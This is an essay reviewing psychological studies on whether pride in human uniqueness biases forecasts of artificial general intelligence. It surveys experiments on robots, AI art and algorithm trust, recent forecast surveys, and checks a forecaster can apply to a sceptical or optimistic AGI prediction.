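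### Robots that resemble people

In *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) suspected that people dislike very humanlike robots because such robots make humans less distinct as a group. They showed participants pictures of mechanical robots, two-legged robots with a roughly human shape, and androids, which look much more like real people. Participants rated androids as the greatest threat to the distinction between humans and robots. They also expected androids to do the most damage to humans, and the perceived threat to the distinction statistically accounted for this expectation.

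In the first of their two studies, the robots' appearance explained how much damage participants expected, but the amount of mind participants attributed to the robots did not. Other researchers repeated the picture experiment in three later studies and again found that a humanlike appearance made people feel less distinct and expect more damage. These results fit the charge of pride poorly, because Turing and later critics thought people were proud of their thinking, and because an AGI could run in a data centre and have no face.

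Human likeness can also make people kinder to robots. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite evidence that people vandalise humanlike robots less often than machine-like ones and treat them less harshly. They list other explanations for unease about humanlike robots, such as an instinct to avoid danger and reminders of death.

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied reactions to what robots do rather than how they look. Participants watched a video of robots that either could disregard human commands or could only obey them. Those who saw the robots that could disobey thought robots were a greater threat to human identity, as well as to jobs, safety and resources, and were more opposed to robotics research. Pride may have contributed to that opposition, but people have good reason to worry about a robot that ignores orders whether or not they take pride in humanity.

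An experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) managed to separate these threats. The researchers led some participants to believe that robots could have conscious minds, then compared their ratings with those of another group:

| Threat from robots to | Comparison group | Group that believed robots could have minds |
|---|---|---|
| Human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |
| Jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |
| Human distinctiveness | 4.08 | 5.06 |

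Only the difference in distinctiveness was statistically significant. If there were no real effect, a difference at least that large would occur less than 2% of the time. So people can feel that robots threaten human distinctiveness without becoming more worried about their jobs or safety.

But the people who felt this threat more strongly liked robots better. They expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff, and they were more interested in having a robot companion. They were also more likely to direct a donation to an organisation that supported robots. Someone who finds machines threatening to human uniqueness therefore won't necessarily judge them harshly.

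### Changing what it means to be human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the best human players at the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing the news often turned to what AI couldn't yet do. In *The AI Effect* (2023), they tested whether news of AI's progress changes people's idea of what makes someone human.

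In a survey, 200 people rated humans and AI on 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. Respondents rated humans above AI on all 20, but the gap was much larger for the distinctive ones.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a main experiment in which about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. Further experiments got the same result, even when the researchers only mentioned that AI was improving. The survey and the four experiments had 5,111 participants in total.

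Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about AI to downgrade the attributes that humans share with it, but these participants still considered logic and language just as essential to being human.

In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) studied a similar reaction, which psychologists call social creativity. For example, a school that loses every football match may start to take more pride in its orchestra. In a preliminary study, the researchers found that an AI's victory over a human Go champion threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. They proposed that people compensate by placing more value on other human qualities.

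This reaction could make it easier to accept AGI. Someone who decides that love and humour matter most can admit, with little loss of pride, that machines will soon reason as well as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ten abilities, which include reasoning and memory but not love or morality. A reader who now values morality more has no obvious reason to forecast a later date for AGI under that definition.

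The reaction could still make a forecaster predict a later date by changing what they mean by AGI. Landgrebe and Smith's idea of AGI includes emotions, a will and moral thinking. A person who came to see those as essential after reading about AI might start to require them of an AGI, and so expect it later. Researchers would miss this unless they asked what the person meant by AGI.

AI can also lower people's opinion of other humans. In the *AI-induced dehumanization* experiments, people who saw AI with social and emotional abilities attributed a more humanlike mind to it. They then rated people, including employees, as less human, and sometimes treated them worse. Their view of people had moved towards their view of machines. The effect weakened when the AI had abilities that no human could have. So people don't always defend human uniqueness when machines resemble them.

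Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. Monin expected the effect to grow as AI improved, but both also wondered whether people would get used to the news and stop reacting. Some of their "distinctive" attributes may need rechecking, since many people now talk to chatbots that make jokes and appear to have a personality.

### The same art with a different label

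Experiments on art come closer to measuring a biased judgement, because participants can see what they are judging. *Defending humankind* (Millet et al., 2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 people judged the same artworks under different labels. People liked a work less when it was labelled as made by AI. They considered it less creative, and this made them feel less awe.

The penalty was larger among people who believed more strongly that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues interpret the penalty as a defence of a human-centred worldview, which AI threatens by entering one of the last areas where people seemed unique.

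Part of the penalty may be reasonable. A photograph and a very realistic painting can look almost identical, yet people admire the painting more once they know how the artist made it. "Creative" describes how someone made a work as well as how it looks, so the label gives viewers relevant information. Someone who believes only humans are creative will also rate AI art as less creative to be consistent. One would need to know why they hold that belief before attributing the rating to pride.

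People had also seen little AI art when these experiments took place, so some may have disliked it because it was unfamiliar. In that case, the penalty should shrink as AI art becomes common. But if people are defending human uniqueness, the penalty could grow as the art gets better. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the experiment every year with the same works.

Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, studied how such labels affect people's view of themselves. Participants who believed that AI, rather than another person, had made the creative work they saw became more confident in their own creativity. This is probably because they were comparing themselves with something they considered a poor artist, which would mean their low opinion of AI came before the boost to their pride.

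### Trusting algorithms and giving up on them

*Algorithm Appreciation*, a 2019 paper by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, reported that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. If pride made people underrate machines in general, we would expect the opposite. In one experiment, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw another estimate and could then revise their guess. Everyone saw the same estimate, but half believed that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people.

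The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

People who thought an estimate came from an algorithm moved their own guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for people who thought it came from other humans. A 45% shift would take someone who first guessed 150 pounds and then saw an estimate of 170 to 159. The difference between the groups is about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small to medium.

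People also preferred an algorithm's advice on how popular songs would be and how attracted one person would be to another. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than others did, which made their answers less accurate. These people may have been too proud of their own judgement, but that is different from pride in the human species. Pride in one's own judgement fits the resistance of Turing's "masters", who didn't want a machine to take over their work.

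*Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, found that people readily lose trust in algorithms. In one study, participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They could then bet on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. About two thirds of those who hadn't seen the model's earlier forecasts chose the model. Only about a quarter of those who had seen them did, even though the model had been more accurate than the participants.

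Participants gave up on the model after mistakes that they would forgive in a person. Pride is one possible reason. Another is that people expect a person to learn from a mistake and a simple formula to repeat it, and they are often right. Giving up on the model still lost the participants money, because an imperfect model can be the best option available.

Both papers' results are hard to explain if people are prejudiced against machines in general. Pride might matter only for abilities that people consider central to being human, such as artistic creativity. If so, it should affect forecasts of machines that do mathematics or office work less than forecasts of machines that write great novels.

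### Late forecasts without pride

People can underestimate AI for reasons unrelated to their self-image. The main hypothesis of *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) is that people judge AI as if it were a person, assuming that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and that success or failure at one task reveals a general level of ability.

This would lead some people to expect AGI much too late and others much too early, even if they don't care whether humans are special. Someone who sees a chatbot fail to count the letters in a word may conclude that it can't do anything harder, because an adult who failed at that would struggle with most things. Someone who sees it pass a law exam may assume it can do a lawyer's job.

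*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews other mental shortcuts that could distort people's views of AI. People may give too much weight to examples that come easily to mind, such as a recent film about killer robots. They may also ignore how often similar projects have succeeded, and so misjudge how hard AGI is.

Davies and Roy-Stang suggest asking people how positive or negative their encounters with the idea of advanced AI were, to see whether the first and most recent ones best predict their present view. A similar study of forecasts would show whether the dates people predict for artificial general intelligence depend on what they happened to read.

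People also tend to underestimate how fast things grow when they keep doubling, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles its total cases every day. After 27 days it has infected less than 1% of humanity, and seven days later it has infected everyone. Someone who judged the danger from the first 27 days would think there was plenty of time. If AI's abilities keep growing in this way, anyone who makes the same mistake about AI will expect AGI later than it arrives.

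### The nearest test of forecasts

Meikle and Bonner (2024) studied exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning together in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. They ran two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. Participants underestimated what AI could do, and they rejected unpleasant consequences of fast progress even when they had predicted the rate of progress themselves. In one question, participants imagined that AI would equal human intelligence in 20 years and said how positive they felt about that future.

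Meikle's explanation is close to Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objection. He says people want humans to be superior to AI and may therefore be "sticking our head in the sand". But the unpleasant consequences his dissertation lists include mass unemployment and threats to human survival as well as machines surpassing people, so someone who refuses to believe in such a future may be afraid of losing a job or dying.

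Exponential growth is hard to estimate, even for people who study it. To illustrate the bias, Meikle offers a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times, which he says comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The penny would grow to about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

Researchers also need a reliable record of what AI can do before they can say that people underestimate it. Meikle's dissertation presented IBM's Watson as a success in cancer care and pointed to self-driving Ubers in Pittsburgh. Watson disappointed many doctors, and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022. Uber gave up its self-driving project in 2020. A participant who doubted either technology in 2018 would have looked biased at the time, even though later events made that doubt look sensible.

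Other surveys measure either people's feelings about advanced AI or when they expect it. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. People with positive feelings about this future tended to have positive attitudes to AI (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match), and people who feared it tended to have more negative attitudes (−0.30). The researchers didn't ask when people expected it to happen.

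*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and members of the public about when AI might have subjective experience, a trait that many people would consider distinctively human. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance that such an AI will exist, and their forecasts didn't differ significantly overall. But respondents weren't asked how much they wanted humans to be unique, so the survey can't show whether pride affected the dates.

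No published study seems to have tested whether people who believe more strongly in human uniqueness, or who feel it is under threat, predict later dates for AGI. The claim that pride makes people predict later dates is therefore an inference from experiments about attitudes.

### An experiment that would test the claim

To test whether pride biases forecasts, researchers would have to change how threatened people feel and see whether their forecasts change. A correlation between belief in human uniqueness and later predicted dates wouldn't be enough. The belief might have pushed people's forecasts later, or they might believe in human uniqueness because they had good reasons to think AGI was far off.

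Repeating Santoro and Monin's experiment with an added question about when artificial general intelligence will arrive wouldn't be enough to test whether pride biases forecasts. An article about AI's progress informs readers and may also threaten their pride. The information should make forecasts earlier and wounded pride should make them later, so the two effects might cancel out.

A better experiment would reduce the threat to people's pride without changing what they learn about AI. Psychologists often make people less defensive by asking them to write about something they value. Half the participants could write about what they most admire in other people, and the other half about their morning routine. Everyone would then read the same article about AI's progress and forecast when AGI will arrive. If pride makes people predict later dates, the group that wrote about what they admire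 should predict earlier dates than the other group.

Researchers should also ask all participants about a technology that doesn't threaten human pride, such as commercial fusion power. If writing about people they admire merely made participants more optimistic about technology, their fusion forecasts would change too. As in Kunda's coffee study, the effect should be largest among those with the most at stake, so researchers should measure belief in human uniqueness a few weeks beforehand, and should measure fear of losing a job separately.

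The forecast question would need very careful wording. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers in which different wordings moved the median date by more than 69 years. Respondents would also need a way to say that AGI will never arrive. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that most Swedes think it never will, but the fixed-probability question in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* didn't allow that answer.

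Asking for the probability of AGI by a certain year would be safer than asking for a date. When members of the public gave a date for AI with subjective experience, the median was 2050 but the average was 2179, because some people named years far in the future. A few such answers could hide a real difference between two groups.

Suppose each participant gives the probability that a machine will meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition by 2040, and the answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

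$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 392 \text{ people}$$

Two groups of this size would be enough for the main comparison, but researchers would need many more people to learn whether the effect depends on belief in human uniqueness. They should also repeat the experiment with AI researchers, whose forecasts carry more weight. A difference of 5 points would be evidence that pride affects forecasts, but it would explain little of the disagreement between someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance and someone who gives it 90%.

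## How to check a forecast for self-regard

Nobody has measured how much pride biases AGI forecasts, so forecasters can't correct for it by a known amount. But they can study how earlier predictions went wrong and check their own for the same mistakes.

### The record in both directions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 they were still far from able to. He had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, which was thirty years too early.

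Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who compared a rival's simulation unfavourably with an ant's brain, said in 2009 that it was possible to build a detailed simulated human brain within ten years. He knew as well as anyone how complicated neurons are, but this didn't make him cautious. In 2015 his project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has almost three million times as many.

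The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case for doubt in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). He thought that people mostly rely on unspoken know-how, as when they recognise a face, and that programmers could never write it all down as rules. He was right that predictions like Simon's would fail, and by the early 1990s many AI researchers shared his doubts about hand-written rules.

Dreyfus was wrong to suggest that AI would soon reach its limits. He mocked a chess program that had lost to a ten-year-old, and in 1967 a better program beat him. More importantly, he had found a real obstacle for programs made of explicit rules, but engineers made progress with neural networks, which can learn much of the know-how he described from examples.

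Pride may also have affected the other side of this dispute. Dreyfus recalled that colleagues in AI didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. Simon told him that people stung by his writing were likely, "in their human weakness", to retaliate.

Famous cases are a poor sample, because people remember the predictions that failed badly. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Forecasters most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a forecaster who picks such a date can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong before retiring.

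Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, perhaps because they hope it will save them. Of 55 predictions, 12 (22%) were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would fall in that range, so 22% is little more than chance.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested in another way whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If they do, older people should expect it much sooner. The correlation between age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is almost zero. This also counts against the idea that proud people place AI just after their own deaths, because that would produce the same pattern. It doesn't rule out that pride leads people to add, say, thirty years to their forecasts at any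 age.

Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how people reached their predictions rather than whether they were experts. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. People working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. Wishful thinking could explain the difference, but so could career choice, since someone who thinks AGI is near has more reason to work on it.

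### What forecasters expect now

Recent surveys give dates from the 2040s to the end of the century, depending on who answers and what the question is.

| Who answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
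| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

The first two dates come from AI Impacts' latest survey, which appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecast date for machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. About 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and the sample probably includes too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. But Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

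A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 56-year gap between the first two dates is hard to explain. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Pride would need a very large effect to shift a forecast as much as a change of wording does.

The other two dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100.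 The 2050 date assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%.

Experts have recently underestimated AI on shorter-term questions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a test of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

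An older, broader set of forecasts dates from 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology and weapons. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* also reports that the superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

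So these forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Pride could explain why they underestimated AI in particular, but so could exponential growth bias, since AI's scores were rising unusually fast.

### Five checks on a sceptical forecast

Suppose an editor called Ruth gives AGI a 10% chance by 2040. She makes the common argument that the human brain is the most complex object known, and she admits that she would hate to see a machine match it.

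**She should name the ability and the test in advance.** Armstrong and Sotala recommend restating a prediction in terms of something people can observe. People can already check Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, but they can't check a prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 until someone explains what would count as one.

Ruth's first answer is that machines will lack "real understanding", which nobody can test. She then settles on a test in which an AI must join an office, learn the job from its colleagues over three months, and do work that managers rate as highly as a typical new employee's. If a machine passes in 2031, the AI effect may still lead her to decide that the test was too easy, but she will have to admit that she expected it to be hard and was wrong.

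**Ruth should replace "human" with another species.** Elephant brains are also among the most complex systems known. If complexity makes a brain hard to match, engineers should struggle to match an elephant's intelligence too. Ruth finds this much less convincing, so complexity can't be her whole reason. She may be proud of being human, or she may have noticed a real difference, such as language, and not mentioned it. Landgrebe and Smith are at least consistent on this point, because they think engineers can't match a crow's intelligence either.

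Armstrong and Sotala suggest a similar exercise, which is to ask whether a prediction would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. Ruth took her view of the brain from a famous neuroscientist, so she should ask whether she would accept the conclusion about machines from someone less impressive.

**Ruth should name a property that AGI needs** and say why engineers won't provide it by 2040, as in Kokotajlo's version of this test. She chooses memory that lasts for months, which her office test clearly requires.

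Ruth then has to decide whether such memory needs a new idea or only money and hard work. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take, but bad at predicting insights. Mathematicians rarely guess when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859. But an idea that nobody can predict might also come next year, so if memory needs one, Ruth has a reason to give a wide range of dates, not just a late date.

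**The forecaster should argue the opposite case.** Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this method in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read studies that disagreed about whether it deters murder. They tended to find the study on their own side more convincing, and their views became more extreme. Telling them to be as fair as possible didn't help. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

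Ruth was impressed by AI agents' failure to produce acceptable research from the questions behind two unpublished papers. If the agents had succeeded, she would have objected that two papers were far too few, and the same objection applies to their failure.

**She should score her earlier forecasts.** Armstrong and Sotala note that experts do best when they quickly find out whether they were right. Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but Ruth can score her forecasts for 2025, which she made at the end of 2024:

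| Event by the end of 2025 | Ruth's probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 10% | 0.8100 |
| AI solves 40% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 5% | 0.9025 |
| AI completes 70% of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks | 20% | 0.6400 |

All three events happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives final scores of 40.7% on FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld.

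The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't:

$$\frac{(0.10-1)^2 + (0.05-1)^2 + (0.20-1)^2}{3} \approx 0.784$$

Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Ruth would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

### What a bad score means

The three events that make Ruth's score look terrible were closely related. Models that reason step by step improved quickly in 2025, which helped with all three tasks. If the events had been independent, her probabilities would have implied a chance of 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or one in a thousand, that all three would happen. If the least likely event always came with the other two, the chance was 5%, and one careful forecaster in twenty would have had the same bad luck. We may therefore learn little more about Ruth from all three events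 than we would from one.

A critic who looked back over 2025 for things that had surprised Ruth would certainly find some, so Ruth should choose the questions beforehand and include some that she expects to overestimate.

The superforecasters of 2022 did about as badly as Ruth on a similar set of questions. They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% that AI would reach the scores it later reached on three benchmarks. Scored as three yes-or-no forecasts, these give a Brier score of 0.774, compared with 0.50 for the experts. But across all 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could score, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields.

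Even a long record of underestimating AI wouldn't show that pride was the cause, because Ruth may have been relying on old results. The best FrontierMath score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24%. Someone who had last checked in November would have thought a score of 40% was much further away.

Ruth could check for pride by comparing her mistakes across subjects. Pride is a more likely explanation if she underestimates AI at writing, which she values, but not at reading X-rays, which she doesn't care about. It is less likely if she is equally wrong about batteries. She would need dozens of forecasts to see such a pattern, and it may also arise because she knows more about some subjects than others.

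### The forecaster who wants AGI soon

Suppose Leo, who runs an AI company, gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 because benchmark scores are rising fast. His motive for favoring an early date is as strong as Ruth's for favoring a late one.

Leo must also name a test and stick to it, so that he can't call a much weaker system AGI in 2030. He too can check his forecast by changing the species. If he thinks high scores on human exams mean that machines will soon match people at everything, he should be just as confident that they will soon match a crow at building a nest. If he isn't, he may be treating exams as a measure of intelligence because he is good at them.

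The third check is harder for Leo than for Ruth. She has to identify only one necessary property that engineers won't provide in time, while he has to argue that every necessary property will be in place. Armstrong and Sotala found that people who predict AI from the growth of computing power often skip this argument. They assume that hard work will be enough without explaining why no new insight is needed.

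To argue the opposite case, Leo should imagine that benchmark scores had stalled. If he would then have called benchmarks a poor guide to intelligence, he can't rely on them when scores rise.

Leo's earlier forecasts may well score better than Ruth's. Epoch AI analysed predictions that 421 people made about 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group's views were much closer to Leo's than to Ruth's.

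| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were too cautious about some things and too bold about others, with no general tendency to exaggerate. But this isn't much support for AGI by 2030, because those who expected it after 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it earlier. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores reflect general intelligence.

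Three quarters of these people gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, so they weren't simply predicting what they wanted. AI Impacts suggests testing for wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Leo would be a better candidate for that test than most of this group.

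### Which methods improve forecasts

Looking inward for bias is unreliable. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people think they are less biased than others. Ruth and Leo would probably each find the other's motives obvious and their own harmless. Lord and colleagues' experiment also suggests that asking a specific question about the opposite result can help, but a general promise to be fair won't.

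Training improves forecasts modestly. In a forecasting tournament that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015, some volunteers took about an hour's training in probability and common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that this improved their Brier scores, a measure of accuracy, by 6% to 11%. The tournament's questions were mostly about world politics and were settled within about a year, so the benefit may be smaller for a forecast of AGI by 2040.

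Combining forecasts helps more. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals also didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, Ruth should start with the trend and explain any departure from it.

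None of these studies tested whether a method removes pride in human thought. Taking a median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but if most forecasters share the same pride, the median will still reflect it. Extending a trend avoids that problem, although someone still has to choose which trend to extend.
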